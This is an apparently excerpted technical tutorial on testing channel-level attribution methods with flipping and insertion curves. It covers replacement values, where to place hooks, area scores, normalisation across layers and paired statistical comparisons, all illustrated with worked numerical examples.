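Ranking by activation gives the order 4, 2, 3, 1. Switching off channel 4 first raises the output from 7 to 11, because that channel was lowering it. The output then falls to 8, 2 and 0. In insertion, the output first drops to −4 and then goes to 5, 5 and 7. The table below also includes the order 2, 3, 1, 4, which removes the two substitutes one after the other, and the average over all 24 possible orders.

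| Order | Flipping | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 4 (gradient times activation) | 7, 4, 2, −4, 0 | 0, 9, 11, 11, 7 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 (activation) | 7, 11, 8, 2, 0 | 0, −4, 5, 5, 7 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 7, 4, −2, −4, 0 | 0, 9, 9, 11, 7 |
| average of all orders | 7, 6.75, 5.5, 3.25, 0 | 0, 3.25, 5.5, 6.75, 7 |

In a real network, the output with the whole layer off is rarely zero, because biases and shortcuts still contribute to it. This output and the intact output are the same for every ranking, so rankings can differ only in the part of the curve between them. The area under or over the curve is a common summary of that part.

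### Step size and number of runs

For a layer with n channels, flipping takes n + 1 runs. Insertion adds n − 1, because it shares both end points with flipping, so the total is 2n, or 1,024 runs per prediction for a layer with 512 channels. Testing 100 predictions in 20 such layers would take about two million runs for each scoring method.

Removing several channels at a time reduces the number of runs proportionally. With 20 steps of about 26 channels each, the same experiment takes 80,000 runs. The removal order is also known in advance, so no run depends on another's result, and we can process many runs in one batch.

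Large steps lose detail, however. In steps of two channels, the gradient-times-activation order in the example gives a flipping curve of 7, 2, 0, which misses the dip to −4 because the last step removes channels 3 and 4 together. The activation order gives 7, 8, 0, which misses the rise to 11. If there is enough compute, it makes sense to remove the first channels one at a time, since the explanation ranks them as most important.

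We also have to decide when to stop the test. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15 per cent of the pixels in their pixel tests, because the altered image looks less and less like anything the network has seen. Dreyer and colleagues plot concept flipping all the way to 100 per cent of the channels. The same problem arises with channels, since a layer with 90 per cent of its channels set to zero is also an unusual input for the layers above.

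Stopping early can be misleading, though. In a pixel-flipping experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, the output fell fastest at first for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients while fading in the image, but then leveled off. It is safest to compute the whole curve and look at the early part separately.

### Random order and best order

As in pixel flipping, a curve is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing it with the curve for a random order, which represents an explanation that contains no information, and the curve for the best-scoring order found by brute-force search.

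In the example, the activation ranking does worse than the random average at the first two flipping steps and at all three intermediate insertion steps. Without the random curve, we might have taken the eventual fall of the activation ranking's curve from 11 to 0 as a sign that the ranking identified important channels.

A single random order can skew the result by chance, so it is better to average the results of several orders for each prediction, or to draw a new order for each prediction and average over all predictions. One set of full runs gives the random baseline for both flipping and insertion. A reversed random order is still random, so the average insertion curve is the average flipping curve in reverse, as the last row of the table shows.

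Beating a random order may be easy. After a ReLU, some channels are zero for any given image, and a random order wastes steps removing them. A ranking that puts the active channels first can beat it even if it ignores the class. Ranking by activation is therefore a useful extra control, and Dreyer and colleagues include both this ranking and a random order.

Trying every removal order is possible with four channels but not with 512. A faster approach is to try removing each remaining channel at every step and keep the removal that lowers the output most. This takes n(n + 1)/2 trial runs for n channels, or 131,328 for 512, and doesn't always find the best order. For example, it may not remove either of two interchangeable channels until late, even if removing both would lower the output sharply.

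### Scoring once or after every removal

Removing a channel can change how much the others matter. In the example, once channel 2 is off, channel 3 determines the maximum. Its gradient rises from 0 to 3 and its score from 0 to 6, so if we rescored the channels, we would remove channel 3 next. The order would become 2, 3, 1, 4, and the flipping curve would be at −2 after two steps instead of 2.

That is a steeper fall, but it no longer tests the original explanation, in which channel 3 contributed nothing and ranked below channel 1. It tests a series of explanations, each for a network with a different set of channels missing. Scoring again is sensible for finding a small set of channels that brings the output down, but we should score only once if we want to check the scores we would show someone for this prediction.

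Dreyer and colleagues compute the attribution scores once, rather than again after each removal. Gevaert and colleagues separate tests that need only a finished set of scores from tests that rerun the attribution method, and they put deletion and insertion in the first group. Recomputing the scores after every removal would move flipping into the second group. It would also add a backward pass at each step for gradient methods and LRP, and we could no longer run the steps of one curve as a batch.

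Another problem is that insertion starts with every activation at zero, so gradient times activation would score every channel zero and we would have no way to choose which channel to insert first.

### Insertion is flipping read backwards

After k steps of insertion, the top k channels are on and all the others are off. Switching off the other n − k channels in the intact layer gives the same state, and therefore the same output, because the output depends only on which channels are on. Insertion in descending order therefore passes through the same states as flipping in ascending order, but in reverse.

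In the example, flipping in ascending order removes channels 4, 3, 1 and 2, in that order. The output goes from 7 to 11, 11, 9 and 0. The insertion curve has the same values in reverse (0, 9, 11, 11, 7).

This only works if a removed channel gets the same value in both tests. Petsiuk and colleagues' pixel tests don't do this, because deletion and insertion replace missing pixels with different values.

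Gevaert and colleagues state the same relation for pixels, and add that it makes the two average scores equal when the tests run to the end. With their formulas the averages actually differ slightly, because one includes the intact image but not the empty one, while the other does the reverse. The difference is noticeable with four channels (9.5 against 7.75) but hardly matters with hundreds.

If the tests stop early, however, they share no states. Inserting up to 15 per cent produces images with at most 15 per cent of their original pixels, while removing the least important 15 per cent produces images with at least 85 per cent.

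Insertion is the same kind of intervention as flipping, but it provides new information. Flipping in descending order and insertion share only their end points. At every step in between, flipping shows what the network does with only the lower-ranked channels, and insertion with only the higher-ranked ones.

### When channels can replace each other

Flipping tests which channels are necessary for the output. A steep fall means that the remaining channels can't make up for the ones we removed. Insertion tests which channels are sufficient, so a steep rise means that the restored channels can produce the output without the rest. If every channel added a fixed amount to the output, the two tests would give the same answer, and descending order would be best in both. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes pixel flipping for treating features as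 if they were independent in this way, and argues that deletion and insertion tests share its flaws.

In the example, the channels aren't independent, and no ranking is best on both tests. The order 2, 3, 1, 4 gives the lowest possible output at every step of flipping because it removes channel 2 and then its substitute, channel 3. The order 2, 1, 3, 4 gives the highest possible output at every step of insertion because channel 3 adds nothing once channel 2 is on, so it can come later. Each is the only order that achieves the best result at every step of its test.

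Both orders come from reasonable scoring methods. Gradient times activation gives the order that does better at insertion. Shapley values, which average a channel's effect over all orderings, give the other. Channel 3 adds 6 if it comes before channel 2 and nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 3. Channel 2 adds 9 if it comes before channel 3 and 3 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 6. The Shapley values for all four channels are (2, 6, 3, −4), so the order is 2, 3, 1, 4.

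We would conclude from the flipping test alone that Shapley values are more faithful than gradient times activation, and from the insertion test alone that they are less faithful. The two methods agree about channels 1 and 4, and differ only in how they divide 9 points of credit between channels 2 and 3. Gradient times activation gives all 9 points to the channel that determined the output in this image, while Shapley values give some to the substitute. Neither division is wrong about the network, so a small difference between two methods on one of these tests may only reflect how they treat substitutes.

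The same thing happens with larger groups. If a layer has several groups of interchangeable channels, flipping favours rankings that list a whole group before moving on to the next, because the output doesn't fall until the last member of a group is removed. Insertion favours rankings that take one channel from each group first. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels for buttons and keys in VGG-16, which suggests that real layers contain near-duplicates, although channels that respond to similar things aren't necessarily interchangeable to the layers above.

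The preferences reverse for channels that work only together: flipping favours rankings that split them up, while insertion favours rankings that keep them together. Suppose the output is min(a₁, a₂) + min(a₃, a₄), with all four activations equal to 1. Removing one channel from each pair lowers the output from 2 to 0, while removing both channels of one pair lowers it only to 1. In insertion, restoring one channel from each pair leaves the output at 0, while restoring a complete pair raises it to 1.

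## What to put in place of a removed channel

The layers above need a number for every channel, so removing a channel means replacing its value with another. Both tests normally use zero, which works well at some points in a network and poorly at others. This choice can affect which scoring method performs best.

### Why zero is the default

After a ReLU, a channel is zero wherever its filter didn't detect what it responds to, so the later layers received zeros constantly during training. Setting a channel to zero has the same effect as deleting its filter, because zeros add nothing to the weighted sums in the next convolution. It also requires no data from other images.

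But "not detected" can itself be evidence. Suppose a channel for sky has a value a of about 5 in nearly every outdoor photograph, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(5 − a), which is about 0 for those photographs. If we set the sky channel to zero, the unit rises to 5, as it would for a photograph of a cellar. This gives the next layer evidence that there is no sky, when we meant only to withhold evidence about the sky.

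### Where to put the hook

The hook has to go after batch normalisation, which would otherwise turn the zero into another value and might even switch the channel on. For example, a channel might have a learned scale of 1, a learned constant of 0.5, a stored mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the hook zeroes the convolution's output before the normalisation, the result is (0 + 2)/1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which the ReLU passes on unchanged. The channel's average after normalisation is 0.5, so the hook has switched the channel on, to two standard deviations above average at every position. To get zero out of this normalisation, the hook would have to set the convolution's output to −2.5.

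The hook must come after the normalisation, but it can go before or after the ReLU, because a ReLU turns zero into zero. Putting it before the ReLU is sometimes easier. In torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, each block of a ResNet-50 calls a single ReLU module three times, so a hook on that module would run three times per block.

Merging the normalisation into the convolution also avoids the problem, so the same line of code gives 0 on the merged network and 2.5 on the original. Dreyer and colleagues don't say whether they also ran the flipping tests on the merged networks, so anyone repeating their tests should check this first.

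In a ResNet, each block adds its input to its own result before the block's last ReLU. Zeroing a channel before this addition removes only what the block contributed, while zeroing it afterwards also removes what earlier blocks contributed. Both tests are reasonable, but they need different scores.

Some newer networks use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. Both functions give zero for an input of zero and approach zero for very negative inputs, but in between GELU dips to about −0.17 and SiLU to about −0.28. Zero still roughly means "not detected", although a channel's usual value may be slightly below it. The difference hardly matters when replacing one channel with zero, but it can add up over hundreds.

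### The residual stream of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. Every block adds an update to these vectors, and the running total is the residual stream. Its closest equivalent to a channel is one coordinate of the vectors across all patches. No ReLU or GELU acts on the total, so a coordinate can be positive or negative, and zero has no special meaning.

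A second problem is that changing one coordinate changes all the others after layer normalisation. Before each block uses a vector, layer normalisation typically subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. For example, (6, 2, 0, 0) becomes (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82). If we set the first coordinate to zero before normalisation, the result is (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58). The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1.73 although we didn't touch it, and the one we removed is −0.58 instead of zero.

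The hidden units inside a block, after the GELU, are cleaner to test because they go straight into the next set of weights. We can also zero a coordinate of a block's update before the block adds it to the stream, so the block contributes nothing at that coordinate.

### Lost evidence or damage

Even with the hook in the right place, the output may fall because the later layers malfunction on activations that never occurred in training, rather than because evidence for the class was removed.

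In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two effects of replacing a value. Deletion removes the information the value carried, and this is the effect we want to measure. Spoofing adds misleading information. The network may treat the image as a different one, as in the sky example, or the new value may contradict the remaining ones and lead to activations that no training image produced.

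Batch normalisation can cause this in the next layer up. Suppose we have switched off a whole layer correctly and the next convolution has no bias, as is common when a normalisation follows it. The convolution then outputs zero everywhere. If the normalisation after it has the same constants as in the example above, it turns the zeros into 2.5. A channel in the upper layer is then active even though nothing was detected in the layer below. Every insertion curve starts from a state like this.

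Pixel flipping has the same weakness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* argues that the lost information and the unnatural image both contribute to the fall in output, so a steep curve doesn't show which caused it.

One reply to this objection is that removing channels in a random order also causes this damage, so comparing a ranking with a random order removes part of the problem. It doesn't remove all of it, because the damage depends on which channels are missing as well as how many.

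Ranking the channels by activation gives a better reply. After a ReLU, zeroing the channels with the largest total activation causes a larger total change in the layer than zeroing any other set of the same size. If the size of the disturbance determined the curve, this ranking should produce the steepest fall. In the tests by Dreyer and colleagues, it did clearly worse than gradients and LRP. This shows that the curves measure more than the size of the disturbance, but it doesn't rule out damage, since a small change in the wrong direction can do a lot of harm.

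Insertion provides further evidence because the logit for "horse" could easily fall in a malfunctioning network, but is less likely to recover as soon as we restore the channels that the explanation ranks highest. The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied could still recognise ski resorts fairly well with 492 of its 512 channels set to zero.

The objection is most serious for rankings that come from a search. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, warn that searching for small image changes with large effects usually finds pathological ones, which exploit quirks of the network. The same could happen if we search for the channels whose removal lowers the output fastest.

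The effect of removing channels also depends on how the network was trained. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout, which switches off a random 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the units at each training step. Removing random units after training had almost no effect on training accuracy until the share removed exceeded the share dropped during training. Convolutional networks with batch normalisation also tolerated removal better than those without it. If one network has a flatter flipping curve than another, the difference may therefore reflect training rather than the attributions.

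### The channel's mean

Instead of setting a removed channel to zero, we can set it to its average over many images. This avoids the problem with the sky channel, because 5 is a normal value for it. It also helps when we remove a whole layer. A convolution is linear, so if all its inputs are set to their averages, its output is close to its own average. In the batch normalisation example, that gives 0.5 instead of 2.5.

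The mean is an odd replacement, though, for a channel that is usually at 0. If a channel for manes is at 10 in one image out of ten and at 0 in the rest, its mean is 1. Setting it to 1 gives the later layers a weak mane signal at every position, which no image produces. Setting hundreds of channels to their means gives the later layers weak signals for everything those channels detect.

Morcos and colleagues compared setting removed channels to zero with setting them to their means, which they computed separately for each position. They removed more and more channels from convolutional networks with ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Setting the channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means.

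Zero and the mean both remove all information about the image from the channel, so the extra damage from the mean must come from spoofing. This supports using zero for networks of this kind. But the comparison covers one small data set and measures overall accuracy instead of the logit for a single prediction, and the paper presents the result only as a graph.

The mean must come from other images. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment of an image with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than filling every segment with the same colour. The equivalent mistake with channels is to replace each activation with the channel's average over positions in the same image. If the network then averages the channel over positions, as many classifiers do after the last convolution, the replacement does not change the output. The images should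 also come from many classes, because a mane channel's average over horse pictures still contains evidence for "horse".

### Values from another image

Resampling replaces a channel's activations with those from another image. Each channel then looks realistic by itself, but it carries evidence about the other image. If the original picture shows a horse and we take channels from a picture of a giraffe, the resulting activations represent something between the two animals. If the other picture also contains a horse, we may put back the evidence we were trying to remove.

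If we use a single donor image for all channels, the fully replaced layer is identical to the donor's. In a network without shortcuts around the layer, the curve then ends at the donor's own output, which is at least a natural end point. At the steps in between, the layer still mixes channels from two images. The result also depends on the donor, so we need to average over several, and the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of donors.

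Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed random sets of neurons from the attention layers of ViT-Base, a vision transformer, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared replacing each neuron's value with zero, the mean, its most common value ("peak") and values from an image of random pixels. The intact network was 80.3 per cent accurate.

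| Replacement value | Accuracy with half the neurons removed (%) |
|---|---|
| zero | 48.7 |
| mean | 48.7 |
| peak | 47.7 |
| random-pixel image | 39.3 |

The differences between the first three replacements are well within the variation across the random sets. Most of the attention neurons examined in a language model have values spread symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak are nearly the same number for them. The poor result for resampling is weak evidence about donors that are real photographs, because an image of random pixels is unlike anything the network was trained on. With 90 per cent of the neurons removed, accuracy was at most 0.5 per cent whatever the replacement.

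These two comparisons inside vision networks date from 2018 and 2024. A fuller search of work from 2025 and 2026 might find newer ones.

### A fitted constant

Li and Janson choose the replacement by optimisation. For a component of the model, they look for the constant a* that keeps the output as close as possible to the original, on average over many inputs:

a* = argminₐ E[L(f(x with the component set to a), f(x))],

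where L measures the difference between the two outputs. They start at the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss, because a random replacement can't do better on average than the best single value it might draw. Whatever extra loss another replacement causes is therefore spoofing.

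They tested this on GPT-2, a language model, using sentences in which it has to complete a name. For the median component, the loss with the fitted constant was 11 per cent of the loss with zero, 33 per cent of the loss with the mean and 18 per cent of the loss with resampling. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero replacement was spoofing.

Replacing components with zero worked worse here than replacing them with the mean, the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues found. The components were attention heads and whole blocks, whose outputs enter the residual stream without passing through a ReLU, so zero was not their "not detected" value. The result is a good reason to doubt zero as a replacement value in a residual stream, but not after a ReLU.

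Fitted constants are awkward to use in flipping. The best constants depend on which other components are missing, and Li and Janson consider refitting them for every candidate set intractable. A layer with 512 channels would need a new fit at almost every step of every ranking. It would take less compute to fit one set of constants while switching off random groups of channels, and then use that set for all rankings. Li and Janson fit constants in a similar way when searching for small subnetworks, but only in language models.

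We also can't fit the constants to the single image we are explaining, because the best constant would then be the channel's original activation, and removing the channel would have no effect.

### The scores assume a replacement too

The correct score for a channel depends on the value that replaces it. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of moving a channel from its current value to zero. If we replace the channel with its mean m instead, the matching estimate is Σₚ (aₚ − mₚ)gₚ. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2, a mean of 5 and a gradient of 1. Its usual score is 2, which predicts that the output will drop if the channel is set to zero. But setting the channel to its mean raises its activation by 3, so the output should go up by about 3. Testing the usual score with mean replacement therefore penalises it for failing to predict an effect it doesn't estimate.

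Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured this effect for Shapley values of image patches. When the Shapley values and the test both filled missing patches from the surrounding pixels, the Shapley values scored 0.47. When the Shapley values used the data set's average colour and the test didn't, they scored 0.40. The mismatch lowered their score, but they still ranked above LRP, which scored 0.35.

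### What pixel flipping shows about the choice

That paper is mainly about how the fill affects comparisons between attribution methods. Blücher and colleagues built 40 versions of pixel flipping from five fills, four patch sizes and two networks. The fills were the average colour, patches from random training images, a colour from the same image, a simple fill from surrounding pixels, and realistic content generated by a diffusion model. They used each version to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs.

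Removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. Anyone promoting a method could look for a version of the test that favoured it.

They judged each fill by removing patches in random order and averaging the probability of the original class as patches were removed. A high average means that the network can still use what remains of the image. The choice of fill typically changed this average by 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the number of patches and 0.06 for the network. Where the average was low, the random order ranked above established attribution methods, which suggests that the test was mostly measuring damage caused by the fill.

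The diffusion model had the highest averages. Patches from other photographs did badly because, although each patch was natural, they did not match the rest of the image. The average colour did badly in one ResNet-50 but worked well in another whose training included heavily altered images.

They fix this by combining both removal orders. Let M be the area under the curve when the most important patches are removed first, L the area when the least important are removed first, and R the area for a random order. The patch ranking beats random by R − M in one direction and by L − R in the other. These sum to L − M, so R cancels. With this measure, the 40 versions produced only 7 rankings of the methods, which differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the two directions separately.

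The subtraction works equally well for channels. Removing the least important channels first is insertion in reverse, so L − M is the area between the insertion and flipping curves if both use the same replacement value. However, the subtraction cancels only the damage that a random removal order would also cause. The evidence that it makes rankings more stable comes from pixels, and a stable ranking can still be consistently wrong.

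The results for particular fills carry over less well to channels. The network can detect a black patch as an object, while a zero after a ReLU is an ordinary value, and none of these studies used a diffusion model to fill in missing channels. The random-order check does carry over, so we can run it in the layer we want to test and see which replacement value keeps the network working longest.

### Recommendations by layer

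| Where the channel is | Where to put the hook | Replacement | Second value to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with ReLU | after any normalisation | zero | mean over other images |
| Convolution with SiLU or GELU | after the activation function | zero | mean over other images |
| ResNet block, before the addition | after the last normalisation | zero | mean over other images |
| Hidden units in a transformer block | after the GELU | zero | mean over other images |
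| Attention neurons | before the output weights | zero or mean | the other of the two |
| Residual stream | before the layer normalisation | mean of each coordinate | fitted constant |

For a channel that is rarely zero, such as the one for sky, the mean is the better first choice of replacement value, even after a ReLU. A comparison should use the same value for every scoring method and for both flipping and insertion. If a second replacement value reverses the ranking of two methods, the first result isn't enough to call either of them more faithful.

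## How to turn the curves into one score

Testing six scoring methods on 100 predictions produces 600 flipping curves and 600 insertion curves per layer. We usually compare the methods by reducing each curve to an area and averaging the areas, but the averaging can change which method ranks first.

### The two areas

Let F₀, F₁, …, Fₙ be the outputs along the flipping curve, from the intact layer to the empty one, and I₀, I₁, …, Iₙ the outputs along the insertion curve. If we join neighbouring points with straight lines, each piece of the area under the curve is a trapezoid whose average height is the mean of two outputs. We measure the horizontal axis as a fraction of the layer's channels, so each piece has a width of 1/n. With k running from 1 to n, the areas are

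AOC = F₀ − (1/n) · Σₖ (Fₖ₋₁ + Fₖ)/2

AUC = (1/n) · Σₖ (Iₖ₋₁ + Iₖ)/2 − I₀

AOC, the area over the flipping curve, measures change from the intact output F₀. AUC, the area under the insertion curve, measures change from I₀, the output with the whole layer off. Without subtracting I₀, the insertion area would include whatever biases and shortcuts produce alone. AOC and AUC are both averages in logits, so an AOC of 3 means the output was on average 3 logits below its intact value during the test. Heydari and colleagues likewise compute both areas from the change in the logit.

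For the two lists that the earlier code produces, the calculation is

```python
def area(curve):                    # outputs at equal steps
    c = torch.tensor(curve)
    return ((c[:-1] + c[1:]) / 2).mean()

aoc = flipping[0] - area(flipping)
auc = area(insertion) - insertion[0]
```

This assumes equal steps. If we remove 26 channels at a time from a layer of 512, the last step removes only 18, so we have to weight each trapezoid by its width.

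The four-channel example gives these areas:

| Order | AOC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 4 (gradient times activation) | 5.625 | 8.625 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 (activation) | 0.875 | 2.375 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 6.625 | 8.125 |
| average of all orders | 2.25 | 4.75 |

The order 2, 3, 1, 4 scores best on flipping, and gradient times activation scores best on insertion. Two of the insertion areas exceed the total layer effect of 7 (the intact output minus the output with the layer off) because channel 4 lowers the class output and is inserted last.

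Papers treat the end points differently. Samek and colleagues count the intact image as a step with zero drop and divide by the number of steps plus one, and Shanklin and colleagues define the measure the same way. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the intact input. Gradient times activation would score 5.2 under the first formula and 6.5 under the second. Within one layer, these choices can't change which order scores best, because every order has the same end points.

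### What a layer without interactions would score

Suppose each channel adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever else is on. Flipping it then lowers the output by exactly as much as inserting it raises the output, so AOC equals AUC for every order. The channel in position j affects the curve from step j onwards. If it adds vⱼ, then

AOC = AUC = Σⱼ vⱼ · (n − j + ½)/n.

With four channels, the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. In a random order, each channel is equally likely to be in any position, so its average weight is ½, and both areas average half the total layer effect.

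Real layers depart from this because channels interact. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, work out what interactions do to the areas. The interaction of two channels is what they add together minus the sum of what each adds alone. It enters the insertion curve only when the second of the two comes on. By the same reasoning, it leaves the flipping curve as soon as the first goes off. If only pairs interact, this gives

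AUC − AOC = −Σ (interaction × number of positions between the pair) / n,

where neighbours count as one position apart. In the example, channels 2 and 3 add 9 and 6 alone but only 9 together, so their interaction is −6. Gradient times activation places them two positions apart, which gives a gap of 6 × 2/4 = 3, the difference between 8.625 and 5.625. In the other two orders they are neighbours, and the gap is 1.5.

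A gap between the areas therefore indicates that channels interact. AUC is larger when channels can substitute for each other, and AOC is larger when channels only work together. In the tests by Dreyer and colleagues, AUC is larger for nearly every method and network, as we would expect if substitutes are common. Equal areas don't prove that channels are independent, because the two kinds of interaction can cancel out.

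The gap also depends on which output we track. Hama and colleagues point out that logistic regression adds up its inputs on the logit scale but has interactions of every order on the probability scale. If we tracked probabilities, we would usually see a gap even for a layer whose channels add up to the logit, which is a good reason to stay with logits.

Interactions also shift the average score of a random order away from half the total layer effect. In the example, half the effect is 3.5, but a random order averages 2.25 on flipping and 4.75 on insertion. If we used 3.5 as the pass mark for insertion, a ranking with no information would pass, so it is safer to measure the benchmark by running random orders.

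The two deviations from one half always cancel, as Hama and colleagues prove for interactions of any order. The average AOC and AUC of a random order therefore always add up to the total layer effect T, so AOC + AUC − T can serve as a combined score that averages zero for random orders in any layer. In the example, gradient times activation scores 7.25, the order 2, 3, 1, 4 scores 7.75 and activation scores −3.75. The combined score equals the area between the insertion and flipping curves. Samek and colleagues proposed this measure for pixels, and it later stabilised the pixel rankings of Blücher and colleagues.

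### Averaging over predictions and layers

To get one score per network, Dreyer and colleagues ran both tests on 100 randomly chosen predictions in about 20 layers, averaged the areas within each layer, and took the unweighted mean across layers. Heydari and colleagues also used 100 samples and averaged over layers.

A plain mean underweights layers that shortcuts largely bypass, because raw areas scale with the total layer effect, which is small for those layers. In the UNet that Dreyer and colleagues tested, the scores fell with depth in the encoder (the half of the network that condenses the image) up to layer 10. Those deep layers contribute little to the average, however well or badly a method ranks their channels.

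This can reverse a comparison. Suppose we test two methods in two layers with total effects of 10 and 1:

| | Layer 1 (effect 10) | Layer 2 (effect 1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, raw area | 6 | 0.9 | 3.45 |
| Method B, raw area | 7 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| Method A, divided by layer effect | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Method B, divided by layer effect | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

B does better on the raw mean, but A does better once we divide each area by its layer's effect. In the raw mean, B's lead of 1 in the first layer outweighs A's lead of 0.4 in the second, even though A's lead is 40 per cent of the second layer's effect.

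Both means are valid. The raw mean favours the method that finds the channels with the largest total effect on the logit, so it suits readers interested mainly in the layers with the largest effect. The normalised mean measures how well a method orders the channels of a typical layer, which is closer to what people usually mean when they call a scoring method faithful. It is best to report both, along with the layer effects, so that readers can see whether a few layers determined the result.

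### When the layer effect is near zero

Dividing the area by the layer effect fails when the effect is small. Suppose 99 predictions each have a normalised score of 0.6, and the hundredth has an area of 0.5 and a layer effect of 0.01. Its score is 50, which raises the average to 1.09. If the effect were −0.01, its score would be −50 and the average would fall to 0.09.

A layer's total effect can be small even when its channels are important, because their contributions can cancel. For example, if a layer has two channels, one adding 4 to the logit and the other subtracting 4, its total effect is zero. Flipping the channels in the correct order lowers the output by 4 and then returns it to its starting value, so the AOC is 2. The ranking is perfect, but its normalised score is undefined because it requires dividing by the total effect.

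Dividing the layer's mean area by its mean effect, instead of dividing separately for each prediction, prevents a single case from dominating. This still fails if the mean effect is close to zero, so we need to set a minimum effect for including a layer before we see which method benefits from it. We could also add up the areas over all layers and divide once by the sum of the effects. In the example above this gives 0.63 for A and 0.68 for B, so it is stable but, like the raw mean, gives more weight to layers with large effects.

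Edin and colleagues divide by the range of possible scores instead:

(AOC − lowest possible AOC) / (highest possible AOC − lowest possible AOC),

where the limits are the worst and best results that any order could achieve on the same input. In the layer with +4 and −4 the limits are −2 and 2, so the correct order scores 1. In the four-channel example they are −1.625 and 6.625. Gradient times activation scores 0.88, a random order averages 0.47 and activation gets 0.30.

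The limits are hard to find without trying every order. Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds up orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best few at each stage. They estimate that this takes B · n² runs, where B is the number of orders kept and n is the number of features. Keeping five orders was enough for most of their data sets, although one needed 1,000. For 512 channels, keeping even five would take about 1.3 million runs per prediction.

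### Layers with parallel branches

When several branches run in parallel, the score depends on whether we count each branch or their merged output as a layer. Each branch alone has a small effect because the others keep running, so testing the branches separately adds several small areas to the mean, whereas testing the merged output would add a single large area.

YOLOv6, one of the two detectors in the tests by Dreyer and colleagues, has blocks that add up the results of parallel operations. Merging the linear operations of such a block into one convolution doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose a channel contributes 3 to the logit through one operation and 1 through another. Flipping it in the first operation lowers the logit by 3, but flipping it in the merged convolution lowers it by 4. The same network then has two different scores, and the larger one doesn't reflect better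 attributions.

Heydari and colleagues left the branches out for PIDNet, which avoids this problem but changes which part of the network the average covers. Their PIDNet score is a mean over the last four convolutional layers, while their YOLOv6 score is a mean over every eighth layer of 136. Even with identical attributions, we would have no reason to expect the two scores to match.

### Why raw areas cannot rank networks

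Doubling all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer doubles every logit and every area, but it doesn't change the predicted classes or the channel rankings. LRP-epsilon's published flipping scores of 4.54 on the UNet and 1.42 on YOLOv6 therefore don't show that it explains the UNet better than YOLOv6. The scores also use different outputs, the mean logit over a mask for the UNet and the logit of a single box for YOLOv6.

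Dividing by the layer effect removes differences in scale, but a perfect ranking can still score higher on one network than on another. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four inputs. Both models output 1 when all four inputs are present and 0 when none are. The inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Removing the inputs from largest contribution to smallest gives an average drop in output of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both rankings are perfect, and the second scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one input.

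Interactions have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues also compare a model in which either member of a pair is enough with one that needs both. The total effect is again 1 in both models, but the best possible score is 0.6 for the first and 0.925 for the second.

They then measured the limits in text classifiers, where the features are words. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the best possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Across twelve models, normalising by the limits often changed how the models ranked but mostly preserved how attribution methods ranked within a model. On the longer reviews, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores (1 means the same order) was 0.97 for methods in both tests. For models, it was 0.87 when they removed the highest-scored words first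 and 0.47 when they removed the lowest-scored words first.

This supports using raw areas to compare methods within one model. However, those experiments used only one set of features per model, the input words, so they don't test averaging over layers with very different effects. The reversal in the two-layer example can still happen inside one network.

Even the area between the curves depends on more than the quality of the explanation. Samek and colleagues describe it as an indicator of how good the heatmap method and the classifier are, and of how well the replacement removes information without adding its own.

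### Standard errors and paired comparisons

The standard error of a mean over 100 predictions is the standard deviation divided by 10. Predictions differ greatly in their total effect, so the standard error can be large even when one method scores better on almost every prediction. We should therefore compare the methods prediction by prediction.

Suppose method A scores 2, 5, 8 and 11 on four predictions, and method B scores 1.6, 4.4, 7.5 and 10.5. Their means are 6.5 and 6.0, each with a standard error of about 1.9, so the error bars overlap almost completely. But A scores higher on every prediction, by 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean difference is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.04.

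Dreyer and colleagues show standard errors on their curves but not in their table of scores for each network. We therefore can't tell from the table whether LRP-epsilon's score of 4.54 on the UNet is reliably better than LRP-gamma's 4.51.

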